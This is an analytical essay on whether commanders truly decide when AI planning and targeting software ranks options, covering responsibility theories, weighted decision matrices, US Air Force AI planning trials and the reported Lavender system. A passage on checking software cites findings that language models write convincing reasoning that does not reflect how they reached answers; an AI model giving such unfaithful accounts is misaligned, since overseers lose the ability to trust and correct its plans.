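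The difference matters when conditions change. If jamming shuts down both machines and each commander still catches the same share of bad orders, the southern headquarters stops eight in ten and the northern one stops none. But if the southern commander is exhausted and catches only one in five bad orders instead of four in five, the southern headquarters stops six in ten while the northern one still stops nine. An army that cared only about results could reasonably prefer the northern arrangement, as long as it didn't claim that its commander was deciding.

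### Responsibility without a decision

A defender of the account can reply that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to prevent responsibility gaps, not to identify the decider, and that a headquarters with someone like the major in it has no such gap. This describes their aim fairly, but it also limits what an army, a court or the public can learn from a finding of meaningful human control about the officer whose name is on the order.

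It doesn't fully solve the problem, because it leaves open what anyone is responsible for. The major is responsible for letting a plan through, and the commander for signing it unread. Perhaps nobody asked whether silencing one gun was worth the danger to a family. Both officers may be to blame for failing to ask, but neither judged that it was worth it. People who ask for human control over lethal decisions often want a human to have made that judgement, as well as someone to blame if nobody did.

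### Tying the conditions to the commander's office

A more promising reply is to apply both conditions to the commander personally. The published wording allows this, since it refers to the relevant reasons of relevant people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that whether someone can legitimately count as in control depends partly on their position in a recognised structure of duties. Military doctrine provides such a structure. On this reading, the order must respond to the reasons of the commander, c, and c must satisfy both clauses of the tracing condition. In the earlier notation, U(c) ∧ R(c) replaces the claim that some x satisfies both.

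The two conditions are an improvement, because a headquarters fails the test if the software responds only to the major's reasons or if only the major understands the software. But they still don't require the commander to decide.

Suppose software has learned a commander's preferences from two hundred past orders. It drafts the plan the commander would have chosen and adjusts when the commander's views change. The commander knows how it works and accepts the blame for its mistakes. Both conditions, tracking and tracing, then hold for the commander personally. But a commander who signs the plan unread has only ratified a prediction of what they would choose, based on evidence about them, when they were supposed to decide what to do.

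A good chief of staff also knows what the commander would want, and armies value this highly. Such knowledge works best in familiar cases. When truce talks begin or a camp appears where there has never been one, the commander may not have a view yet, and past orders are a poor guide to the view the commander would form. A system can track a commander's reasons about a new case only if the commander has thought about that case or a similar enough one.

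### The commander who stands by

Someone might also say that a commander who reads nothing still counts as deciding, because they would step in if something went wrong. The standard philosophical examples of standing by are *Frankfurt-type cases*, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which someone is ready to intervene but never has to. In one, a demon stands by while Frank Zappa plays the banjo.

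A commander who would have intervened but didn't is in the same position as the demon. The commander had power over the order, but other people and machines produced it. Unused powers of this kind are irrelevant to guidance control, so the theory behind the 2018 account counts against this reply.

The reply works better for a commander who reads each plan and lets it pass because nothing in it is wrong. This commander's reading was part of the process that produced the order, even if it changed nothing, just as a proofreader may read every word of a page without correcting any. Treating this commander like the demon would therefore be unfair.

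It is hard to say which process operated, and the answer affects whether a signature looks like a decision or a ratification. For the commander who spent forty seconds on the summary page, one could describe the process as approval under the brigade's standing procedure, which lets commanders call for the full annex or telephone the liaison officer. Commanders who use it often do stop plans, so on this description the process responds to reasons and the signature looks like a decision. One could also describe the process as forty seconds with a summary page. That process would have missed the families if the page didn't mention them, so the signature looks like a ratification.

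It seems best to hold fixed what the commander looked at and had been told, and to vary the facts that would have shown up there. If the words "200 civilians" on the page would have made the commander stop and read on, the quick glance was responsive to civilians mentioned on the page, but not to anything the page would have left out. The theory doesn't require this choice, and a lawyer defending a careless officer would prefer the broader description.

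Agency law treats silence with similar caution. DeMott explains that a principal who merely stays silent after learning of an agent's act hasn't consented to it. A court may infer consent if past dealings gave the other side reason to treat silence as consent, or if the principal keeps the benefits. An army could adopt such a rule for software that carries out a plan unless the commander objects within ten minutes. The commander would then be responsible for not stopping the plan, even though their silence wouldn't show whether they had considered it or been asleep.

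### Herbert, April and three kinds of responsibility

If commanders can be responsible for orders they didn't decide, the word "responsible" must cover more than one thing. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that writers on responsibility gaps do mean different things by it, such as deserving punishment or having to explain and justify what one did. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, follows the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker in separating three senses:

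- *Attributability*: the choice expresses the value judgements of the person who made it.
- *Answerability*: the person can give the reasons that justify the choice.
- *Accountability*: the person is a fair target of blame or sanction, which usually requires that they knew what they were doing and had control over it.

Making a choice, being able to justify it, and bearing the blame for it often go together, but a manager can take the blame for a choice that an employee made. Someone who relied on an opaque program may be unable to justify the result and still deserve blame for negligence.

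Baum and colleagues (2022) focus mainly on accountability. In the simplest version of their hiring case, Herbert rejects the applicant, April, because she is a Black woman, and he is plainly to blame. Then his company installs a fully automated system, which ranks April last for the same reason. No person has rejected her this time, so perhaps nobody is to blame.

They give two reasons to avoid this outcome. A manager who can expect blame has an incentive to be careful, and April should be able to demand an apology or amends from someone. They compare her with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster. No one wronged Berta, but many people took part in building and using the system that harmed April, so it seems unjust to leave April in the same position.

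Developers could sometimes take the blame, but Baum and colleagues don't think this is enough. So many people contribute to such a system that it can be hard to find anyone responsible, and even a well-tested system can give a biased result that nobody could have foreseen. They therefore want the final choice to rest with a human such as Herbert, who is easy to identify. But his presence achieves little if he can't see why the system ranked April last. Applying the three senses to different versions of the case gives roughly this result:

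| | Herbert rejects April because of her race and sex | Herbert follows a biased system that he has good reason to trust | Herbert ignores an explanation that reveals the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the discrimination attributable to him? | Yes | No | Not clearly, though his carelessness is |
| Can he answer for it? | He can state his reasons, but they don't justify the rejection | No, he can't see the system's reasons | He could have found the reasons, but they don't justify the rejection |
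| Is he accountable for it? | Yes | No | Yes |

Baum and colleagues propose that such systems explain their recommendations by giving reasons. Herbert could then notice if the system had a fact wrong, or if it treated something as a reason that he did not. A commander might likewise know that people still live in a village the software lists as empty. Or the software might list the residents correctly, but its recommendation might give their safety less importance than the commander does.

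Explanations like these would help a commander who wants to decide, but they don't guarantee a decision, because Herbert can click past even a perfect explanation. If he does, he is accountable, since he could easily have known about the bias, but he hasn't decided anything about April's merits. The proposal mainly closes the gap in accountability, which is what Baum and colleagues set out to do.

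### When a decision is someone's own

Zeiser starts from attributability instead. In Zeiser's example, a recruiter named Susan cares about diversity and a balance of men and women, sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and is wary of workaholics. Those judgements make the choice hers when she reads the applications herself, but when software ranks the candidates, she doesn't know exactly how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a stated commitment to diversity.

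An *attributability gap* occurs if the software presupposes values that significantly influence the outcome and the user hasn't endorsed them. Even if Susan happens to share the software's values, she needs some insight into them before the choice can express her judgement. A commander who signs a plan that spares the village, without knowing that the software gave civilian harm any weight, would be in Susan's position, and we could infer little about the commander from the humane order.

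Zeiser considers three ways to close the gap. Users could learn what values the software contains and endorse them, adjust the software to match their own values, or use explanation methods. Explanation methods help only partly, since knowing which part of an image influenced a result doesn't show whether it was reasonable to rely on that part. Values are also especially hard to see in some tools. Zeiser's example is software that recommends cancer treatments by predicting what other doctors would have chosen. It turns those doctors' value judgements into a statistical pattern, so the user can't easily tell why the treatments seemed right to them.

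The remaining option is software that only describes. If it reports that a mole may be cancerous, the doctor and patient still have to choose between removing it, watching it and leaving it alone. But values also shape descriptions, for example when developers choose what to measure and which data to collect. Software that marks "possible fighters" on a map leaves the order to the commander, but someone else has decided how much evidence the label requires. Zeiser concludes that attributability may be a matter of degree, which seems right for a headquarters, where no commander could inspect every assumption.

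Zeiser says that meaningful human control partly addresses this problem but doesn't focus on it. The central argument supports that assessment, because tracing finds a person who understands the system, whereas attributability concerns whether a particular order expresses the judgement of the person who gave it.

Even so, attributability isn't quite the same as deciding. Suppose a commander spends a week studying how the software evaluates plans, endorses every value in it, and then signs a plan without reading it. On Zeiser's account, the order is attributable to the commander to a considerable degree because the plan reflects values they have made their own, but they didn't choose it by weighing the options themselves. Zeiser also leaves open which decisions need this kind of responsibility. For a fuel schedule, an army may only need somebody who has agreed in advance to take the blame.

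### Walton on control without judgement

In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) argues that the missing element is an act. Walton is an independent researcher who runs an AI business, and the paper is a self-published preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He discloses using language models for some of the drafting. The paper offers arguments and examples, not data, so its value depends on whether they are sound.

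Walton's main example is a recruiter who can override a ranking of applicants at any time. The software follows the firm's stated reasons, and people in the firm understand it. Walton thinks the case satisfies both tracking and tracing on a natural reading. But the standard that drove the choice was how likely each applicant was to become a "high performer". The firm can name a responsible person, but nobody there ever considered whether the definition of "high performer" suited this job.

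A defender could answer that the software fails the tracking condition if its definition of merit is biased, because it isn't responding to the relevant moral reasons. Walton replies that somebody first has to judge which reasons are relevant, and the conditions don't supply that judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven largely agree, saying that applying the tracking condition means settling which norms and values a system should follow, and that people may disagree about this. Walton objects that their conditions don't require anyone in particular to settle the question.

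His example of customer support is more useful for the central argument, because nothing in it is biased or wrong. Software sorts requests by how likely they are to escalate, on a definition that everyone accepts. An operator who understands the software works through the list without judging whether the order makes sense. Both conditions hold and the list is fine, but the operator only ratifies it. The example also shows that ratifying without judging is often harmless. Walton says people owe such judgement whether or not the system is right, which seems too strong for a list of support requests. Zeiser's more cautious view, that whether people owe it depends on the kind of decision, fits military work better.

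Walton uses *authorship* to mean judgement that someone has actually exercised and will answer for. He requires it at five points: the ends a system serves, the standards for its output, the checking of that output, its acceptance into action, and the final form that someone stands behind. Unlike Zeiser, he does not think being able to endorse a system's values is enough. The recruiter would defend "high performer" if asked, but she does not have authorship of it because she never chose it.

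He doesn't expect one person to do everything. A doctor can use software to draft a patient's notes and still be their author, because her profession set the standards, she adopted them by joining it, and she checks and accepts each note herself. A general who examines a planning tool's criteria and adopts them for an army would similarly be the author of those criteria, but just buying the tool wouldn't be enough.

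This flexibility makes the account more realistic, but it also brings back the original difficulty. If the major checks the plans and the general sets the standards, most of the authorship is present, yet the commander may still sign without reading. The relevant point is Walton's fourth, acceptance, which he describes as the moment when a person either "exercises judgment or merely ratifies". He asks for "an identifiable party" to make the acceptance a real decision, but doesn't say this must be the commander.

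An added requirement for commanders can therefore be narrower than Walton's five points. For each question that an army reserves for its commander, such as whether an aim is worth the risk to civilians, the commander must personally weigh the considerations and decide the answer before the order goes out. The staff and the software can decide the other questions. Tracking and tracing remain necessary, because the commander with the old map would meet this requirement and still fire into the wood.

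Walton also warns that if the requirement is left out, blame for a choice nobody made tends to fall on the last person to approve it, who is usually junior, easy to replace and least able to refuse the role. He offers no evidence on how often this happens, but a headquarters that has a duty officer sign fire plans overnight, with forty seconds for each, would create the conditions for it.

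## Staff planning and choices that reasons leave open

An army that reserves some questions for its commanders has to decide which ones. Software can safely answer whether a bridge will carry a tank, because any competent engineer would reach the same answer from the same facts. It is harder to decide how much delay a brigade should accept to spare a village, because careful and well-informed officers could disagree. Kozlovski argues that such choices are common and that existing work on meaningful human control cannot deal with them.

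### When reasons don't rank the options

Kozlovski starts from comparativism, the view that a choice is rational because of how the reasons for and against the options compare. If one option is better overall, a person ought to choose it, and if two are exactly equal, they can pick at random. The comparison always needs a standard, so sushi may be tastier than pizza but can't simply be better.

Sometimes the reasons neither make one option better than another nor make them equal, which Kozlovski calls reasons underdetermination. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person must choose a lifelong career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Raz thinks that even if neither career is better, nobody could seriously claim that the two have exactly the same value. If they did, an extra $100 a year for lawyers would make law the better choice, but someone torn between the two would probably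 still be torn.

Raz's "basic belief" is that people usually have several options that would be reasonable either to choose or to pass up. Examples in the literature range from choosing between coffee and tea to deciding whether to have an operation that would prolong a patient's life but leave them in severe pain.

*Incommensurability* is the lack of a common unit for measuring options. A staff can count hours and lives, for example, but has no unit that covers both. Reasons can still rank options without such a unit. An immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is plainly less just than one that sets fair quotas, even though justice has no unit of measurement. Close cases, however, are hard to settle by calculation.

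Kozlovski describes two ways of choosing when reasons don't settle the choice. One, *precisification*, treats the problem as one of vagueness. If it's unclear whether Alex is balder than Bobby, "balder" may have two legitimate meanings, and arbitrarily picking one gives an answer. A staff does much the same when it defines the best plan as the one that gets the most vehicles across the river by dawn.

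The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects this approach. She thinks two options can be *on a par*, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal. A person can then *commit* to one of them, and the commitment creates new reasons to choose that option. Someone who commits to the clarinet then has most reason to pursue music. Chang thinks people shape who they are through choices like this.

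It matters less whether a commander or a programmer chooses the definition of the best plan if any reasonable definition is acceptable. But if Chang is right, software can't make the commitment for the commander, and the choices that reasons leave open are the ones a commander has most cause to make personally. Her examples mostly concern people's own lives, though, whereas a commander's commitments put soldiers and villagers at risk. Two brigade commanders with different commitments would expose neighbouring villages to different dangers. A government might reasonably settle some of these trade-offs in general rules, so that they don't depend on who commands, but that doesn't justify leaving them to a software company.

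### An officer facing a mutiny

In Kozlovski's military example, soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages, poor conditions or extended service. Armies have ended some mutinies by negotiating and others by executing people. The officer in charge has to consider what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing, and may have to weigh justice against expedience or deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd to give every factor a number and calculate the ideal response. He thinks more information or computing power wouldn't help, because several responses are valid and no calculation can show that one is best.

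The example depends on readers sharing this intuition. A sceptic could say that the officer just doesn't know whether executions would restore discipline or spread the revolt. But suppose the officer knew that punishment would restore order in two days and leave three mutineers dead, while negotiation would take two weeks and lose a neighbouring unit a hill. The officer would still have to choose. The sceptic can insist that there is a right answer nobody has found, but an undiscovered answer is not much more useful for planning than no answer. Kozlovski accepts that future research has to establish how widespread underdetermination is.

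He examines three proposals about which reasons a system should track:

- Veluwenkamp wants systems to track normative reasons, but these are often the very reasons that fail to settle a choice.
- Siebert and colleagues propose a *moral operational design domain*, a set of explicit moral limits on what a system may do and which reasons it may consider. An army could use one to forbid any plan that would probably kill more than a fixed number of civilians, but several plans might remain within the limit.
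- Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale could settle every case if each reason had a numerical value, but, as Kozlovski objects, there may be no unit for it.

A defender could reply that tracking only requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, and that picking any option those reasons permit counts as responding to them. On that reading, underdetermined cases don't violate the condition, but the condition doesn't constrain which permitted option the system picks, or who picks it. Kozlovski reads the condition more strictly. The system must determine an action from the relative weight of the reasons, which no system can do when the reasons have no determinate relative weight.

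Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research. Designers could build systems that detect cases where reasons don't settle the choice and flag them for a human, or they could build in precisification or commitments. Some theorists would have software make no recommendation in these cases, but Kozlovski points out that this would make the software far less usable if such cases are common.

### Three plans and three sets of weights

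Staffs often compare plans in a *decision matrix*, scoring each plan on several criteria and multiplying each score by a weight. Suppose a staff has three plans for the river crossing and scores them from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better, so a high score for civilian harm means little harm. The figures are invented.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Own losses | 2 | 3 | 5 |
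| Civilian harm | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Total if speed counts most (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | **3.5** | 3.25 | 3 |
| Total if civilian harm counts most (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 2.75 | **3.5** | 3.25 |
| Total if own losses count most (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 2.75 | 3.25 | **3.75** |

The weights in brackets are for speed, own losses and civilian harm, in that order. With the first set, for example, A's total is 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5.

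Each ranking responds to relevant reasons. If shelling damaged the bridge that A relies on and cut its speed score to 3, A would fall to last place even with the weights that favour speed. If scouts found a refugee camp beside B's route and cut its civilian harm score to 2, B would fall below C when civilian harm counts most. If the enemy moved guns to cover C's crossing and cut its score for own losses to 2, C would fall below B when own losses count most. All three sets of weights therefore pass the kind of test that tracking requires, but each puts a different plan first, so whoever sets the weights decides which plan comes first.

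Small changes in the weights are enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose the other two criteria split the weight left after speed equally. With speed at 0.4, B beats A by 3.3 to 3.2. With speed at 0.45, A beats B by 3.35 to about 3.28. A programmer could choose either setting without suspecting that the choice affects anyone's village.

Tracking does rule out some plans. A plan that scored 2 on everything would score lower than B whatever the weights, so a system that recommended that plan would fail to track reasons. Tracking can also favour one set of weights if the commander has a settled view. If the commander has said that sparing civilians comes first, a system that gives half the weight to speed fails to track that commander's reasons. But the tracking condition doesn't require the commander to have a view, and when they have none, the software's default weights determine which plan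 it recommends.

The formula matters as well as the weights. Suppose a fourth plan scores 4 for speed, 2 for own losses and 3 for civilian harm. None of the others beats it on every criterion, and a commander might reasonably like it as a compromise, but no choice of weights can put it first. It lies halfway between A and B on speed and civilian harm, and is worse than halfway on own losses, so at least one of the two always has a higher total. Software that shows only the winner would therefore never show this plan.

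A weighted total also can't rule out a plan on the basis of a single criterion. If the staff discovered families all along A's route and gave A the worst possible score for civilian harm, A would still tie for first place, at 3.25, when speed counts most. The staff therefore has to remove any plan that faces a defeating reason before adding up the scores.

### From the facts to the approval

Software can settle other things besides the weights before the commander sees them. The table shows what the two conditions would require at each step of the planning cycle.

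| Step | What a machine may fix | What tracking requires | What tracing requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Which reports count, and how many people the village is thought to hold | The estimate changes when people leave or return | Someone knows how old the data are and where the tool miscounts |
| Options | Which plans reach the commander | The set of plans changes with the facts and the intent | Someone knows which plans the tool discards or can't produce |
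| Criteria | What counts, how much it counts, and how hours or deaths become scores | The criteria fit the law, the intent and the commander's priorities | Someone knows the weights and expects to answer for the trade-off |
| Comparison | The scores and the ranking | A changed score can change the ranking | Someone can recognise a wrong score |
| Approval | The default plan, the summary and the time allowed | A refusal or an amendment reaches the units in time | Someone understands what the signature will set in motion and expects to answer for it |

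A commander who gets all their facts from software can still decide between the plans, but a wrong fact may stop one of their priorities from affecting the ranking. Suppose the software mistakenly reports that nobody lives near the river, and every plan gets a 5 for civilian harm. That criterion then adds the same amount to each total. Even a commander who gave it half the weight would get a ranking based entirely on speed and own losses, and nothing in the totals would look odd.

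Something similar happens if the software discards B before the briefing. A commander who cares most about civilians would choose C over A, by 3.25 to 2.75, but would not have decided against B. They could still find B by asking whether any plan keeps the artillery further from the village, if they had time and enough experience to suspect that such a plan exists.

If software has fixed the criteria, a commander who later approves the plan can decide the trade-off only by reopening it. They could ignore the totals and ask how many more hours B would take and how many people it would probably save. Software can safely do the arithmetic but not the scoring, because a 3 for civilian harm may stand for anything from a confident estimate of ten casualties to a guess between none and sixty.

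At approval, therefore, the commander can decide only what the earlier steps left open and anything he or she has the time and knowledge to reopen. With a summary page and forty seconds, the commander can reopen very little.

Planning also fixes some choices that come up after the commander approves the plan. US doctrine uses the term *decision point* for a moment in an operation when the staff expects the commander to make a key decision (E-International Relations, 2022). Staffs usually list in advance the possible responses and the events that would call for each. A commander who writes "if the bridge falls, switch to the ford" before the fighting starts has already made that choice. If software then monitors the battle and reports that the bridge has fallen, the order to switch depends on whether the report is right and whether the commander still agrees with the earlier choice.

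### Who saw the weights

Suppose three commanders sign plan B, and in each headquarters the software gave half the weight to civilian harm and a quarter each to speed and own losses.

One of them set those weights on Monday, before any plan existed, and so decided the trade-off in advance. But it's hard to choose weights in the abstract. Under these weights, a one-point gain on civilian harm is worth two points of speed, and on Monday the commander may not have realised that giving up two points of speed would mean leaving an infantry company alone on the far bank for six hours. They have to look at what the weights produced to decide whether to accept that.

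Another commander sees the software's weights beside the ranking and endorses them. Whether this is a decision depends on whether they compared the alternatives. They might have thought about the infantry company and concluded that the village matters more, or they might have noticed that the weights looked sensible and moved on. If the only explanation on the page is "B ranks first because it spares civilians", it doesn't help them much. Kozlovski imagines software that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy, but can't explain why creaminess should matter more than the pear's sweetness. In a serious version, a doctor has to justify giving an organ to one patient when there are also good reasons to give it to another. Both the doctor and the commander need to know what trade-off the system made. If the page also showed that A would win if half the weight went to speed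 instead of civilian harm, the commander would at least know that there was something to decide.

The same software could discourage officers from deciding. Kozlovski suggests that people who find several options reasonable may feel perplexed and stop contesting the recommendation. An officer who leans towards option C but sees no clear mistake in the recommendation may feel they have no grounds to object.

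The last commander never sees the weights. If they sign because B ranked first, they approve a trade-off made by a programmer or a distant official, possibly without this river in mind. The hidden weights affect only people who rely on the ranking, so the commander could still decide by reading all three plans and judging the consequences, but this would be impossible if the software produced hundreds of plans.

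### Trials of machine-generated plans

The US Air Force has published results from a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the second sprint, held over two weeks in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six companies and one military team watched battle management crews work unaided, then built software to help the crews choose the best available weapon against an identified target. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the software. The software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated thirty times as many options as people did alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

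That is around 300 solutions per problem. A commander who spent forty seconds on each would need more than three hours, so software has to sort them first. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that the tools ranked each recommendation by the situation and the commander's intent. Somebody had to turn that intent into a ranking rule, and any trade-offs in the rule affected which of the 300 a commander would see.

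In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team behind the trials, gives more modest figures. The software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human teams took about 16 minutes to produce three. But the software's options weren't necessarily viable. Claude gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The Department of War says a single adjustment would have raised one algorithm's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

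The third sprint, in September 2025, tested software that drafts whole courses of action. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, that the software took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. One participant described some of the software's plans as 80% solutions that gave her team a good start.

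The gap between 97% and 48% is weaker evidence about planners in general than it seems, because it compares the best tool with typical human performance. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained that the organisers deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations but had to plan for other domains too, using unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Ohlund said that none of the six companies'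 tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The third sprint also can't show whether the tools had learned to deal with cloud. According to Henley, the simulation didn't fully include weather, so people added closed airfields and delays by hand.

For command decisions, the more important limit is the meaning of "viable", which War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains as whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and available forces. Plans A, B and C might all be viable, and a tool that produced only viable plans could still rank them by a trade-off the commander would reject.

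In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools together in an experiment called MASH. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes three functions. The first recommended possible actions against a target, the second ranked the capabilities best suited to each action, and the third added the supporting forces and worked down the ranked list. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) adds that each run combined tools from different teams. If the first tool never suggested surrounding a position and waiting, the others could not rank that option. To satisfy the tracing condition, a person would have to understand how the three tools behave together, and perhaps none of the separate developers does.

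One captain said that a week earlier his team had needed up to an hour for one task, and that it could now complete five or six in the same time. By then the team had practiced for a week and the developers had kept changing the tools in response to feedback, so his estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the software. DefenseScoop reported that analysis of the data was still under way.

The Army has tried similar software. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental planner that the Army took to a large exercise in California in July 2026. Its developers hope to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. They say that communicating intent clearly to machines is a major hurdle, which they address partly by letting leaders draw on a shared map. The article gives no results.

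Army staff colleges have mostly used AI to test plans in war games, where manual adjudication and static maps limit what students can try, as Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) notes. The same journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) presents an experiment with language models at the college as a blueprint for the wider force. In an exercise described in the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, an AI agent found blind spots in students' plans and quickly did calculations that would normally take a staff hours. Software that points out what a plan has missed gives a commander more to weigh, unlike software that hides options. The account isn't independent of the college and doesn't report how many of the blind spots were real.

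The published results of these trials include little about the commander's part. The Air Force's participants were battle managers and other operators, whose job is to prepare options. Ohlund compared them to staff officers who "package the options for the general", and said he wanted computers to do that work and present a better "menu of decisions". The published figures cover how quickly the menu appeared, how many options it listed and how many were feasible. They don't show how often a commander rejected the top plan, whether anyone asked for an unlisted option, or whether commanders knew the trade-offs behind the ranking. Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing did collect data on workload and teamwork, but a light workload doesn't show how hard an operator is thinking. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the effect of generative AI on human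 cognition and decision-making "unexplored".

Later trials may come closer. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes another sprint in 2026 whose scenarios included real-time changes to the rules of engagement. Those scenarios could be used to check whether the software's plans changed with the rules, though Henley gives no figures. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems in which people have to weigh trade-offs "when there is no perfect answer". Such an experiment would have to examine how people chose, because it couldn't score them on whether they found the right plan.

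### Human staffs frame choices too

An experienced officer might think this concern about software is exaggerated. Commanders have always relied on staffs to filter reports, discard options and score plans, and few knew exactly how a major arrived at a 3 for civilian harm. Human staffs also make terrible mistakes. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, cite the 2015 American air strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz. Poor intelligence and communication led US forces to mistake the hospital for a Taliban target, and the strike killed 42 people.

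The objection is right that a commander who signs the staff's preferred plan without asking about its weights has only ratified it, whether the staff work was done by officers or software. If an army demands a real decision in one case, it should demand one in both. Software may even make it easier to decide, because it can recalculate a ranking with new weights in a second, while an officer may not know what weights they used, or may have nudged the scores towards the plan they expected the commander to like.

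Still, commanders can check a human staff in ways that may not work on a machine. Madison and colleagues describe confirmation briefs, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words, and back briefs, in which they explain in detail how they will carry out their part. A captain who has misunderstood the intent will often get the restatement wrong, but a language model can restate an intent perfectly and then produce a plan that doesn't follow it. Kozlovski cites a study by Barez and colleagues, who found that the reasoning such models write out can look convincing without reflecting how they reached their answer. A better check for software would be to change the intent and see whether the plan changes.

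People on a human staff also disagree. The logistics officer may think a plan is impossible while the operations officer likes it, and the commander learns from the argument. If one model writes the estimate, drafts the options and ranks them, a mistake in the estimate can carry into the options and the ranking without anyone objecting. Linking tools from different companies might restore some disagreement, but only if they use different data and somebody checks where their results conflict. A model's preferences can also spread further than a person's. A default setting that favours speed could affect every brigade that buys the software, whereas a chief of staff who quietly favours speed affects one headquarters.

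How much of this happens depends on which staff officers an army keeps. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds, according to War on the Rocks. The article proposes shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keeping the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. It also warns that a headquarters with too little expertise and redundancy may cope badly with combat. Chapa and Cantu (2025) similarly argue in *Human-Machine Planning*, from experience at the Marine Corps staff college, that success with AI depends mainly on whether institutions adapt their structures and processes.

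Madison and colleagues worry that humans could end up merely supervising AI outputs that they don't understand well enough to change. Staff cuts could make this worse over time. Drafting plans is part of how officers learn what a plan can hide, and a commander who never did that work may not know to ask for plan B when the software has left it out. The COA-GPT team intends to study how generative AI changes the responsibilities of planning staffs and which skills planners will need.

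## Approving strikes on machine-nominated targets

Staffs prepare targets as well as plans, and an officer approves a strike late in that process. Merel Ekelhof's 2019 study *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* uses military targeting practice to criticise a debate that had focused on the moment when someone releases a weapon. She argues that, in practice, many people share control over a strike and make most of their choices well before that moment.

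NATO's targeting cycle divides the work among many people. A commander sets objectives and limits. Analysts look for people, buildings and equipment whose loss would serve those objectives, and check that each is a lawful target. Planners match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander, or someone with delegated authority, then approves the targets and assigns forces to them. Crews carry out the attack, and analysts assess the results. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, and relies on coordinates, a damage estimate and a legal opinion that other people produced.

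People were therefore approving targets they couldn't check for themselves long before machines nominated any. Ekelhof's description fits the view that control belongs to a whole system, but dividing the work doesn't guarantee more control. Suppose three reviewers each catch half of the wrong targets they see. One wrong target in eight gets past all three if they look at different evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, but half get past if they all read the same file and miss the same things.

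Software that nominates targets does part of the analysts' work by proposing that a person or place is a lawful target worth attacking. The approving officer may still decide whether to strike tonight or wait until the street is empty, but simply accept the software's claim that the man in the house is a fighter. If that claim is wrong, changing the weapon or the timing does not correct the error.

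### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham of Lavender, an Israeli military system. His main sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza, told him that Lavender rated residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Intelligence staff checked a few hundred of the names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. After that, the sources said, officers could treat the machine's choice almost as an order and did not have to examine the reasons for it.

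One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and added nothing except a stamp of approval. He mainly checked that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's name meant the machine had made a mistake.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In both accounts, software of some kind helped analysts and humans approved the strikes. The accounts differ on whether the list worked as a target list and whether anyone really examined the names.

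Reviewing 37,000 names at twenty seconds each would take about 206 hours, roughly a month's work for one officer. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants even by the army's own standard. Nobody has shown that the army attacked or even reviewed everyone on the list, so these figures are not counts of strikes or deaths.

If the officer's account is right, his review responded to almost none of the reasons against a strike. Suppose Lavender nominates 1,000 people, of whom 100 are not militants, and 5 of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only that each target is a man stops those 5 wrong nominations and lets the other 95 through. His s, the probability of stopping an order that faces a defeating reason, is 0.05. He never stops a correct nomination, so his g is 1. His s and g sum to 1.05, compared with 1 for an officer who signs everything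 without looking. Yet the officer had the power to refuse every name, and a log of his work would show a human approval for each strike.

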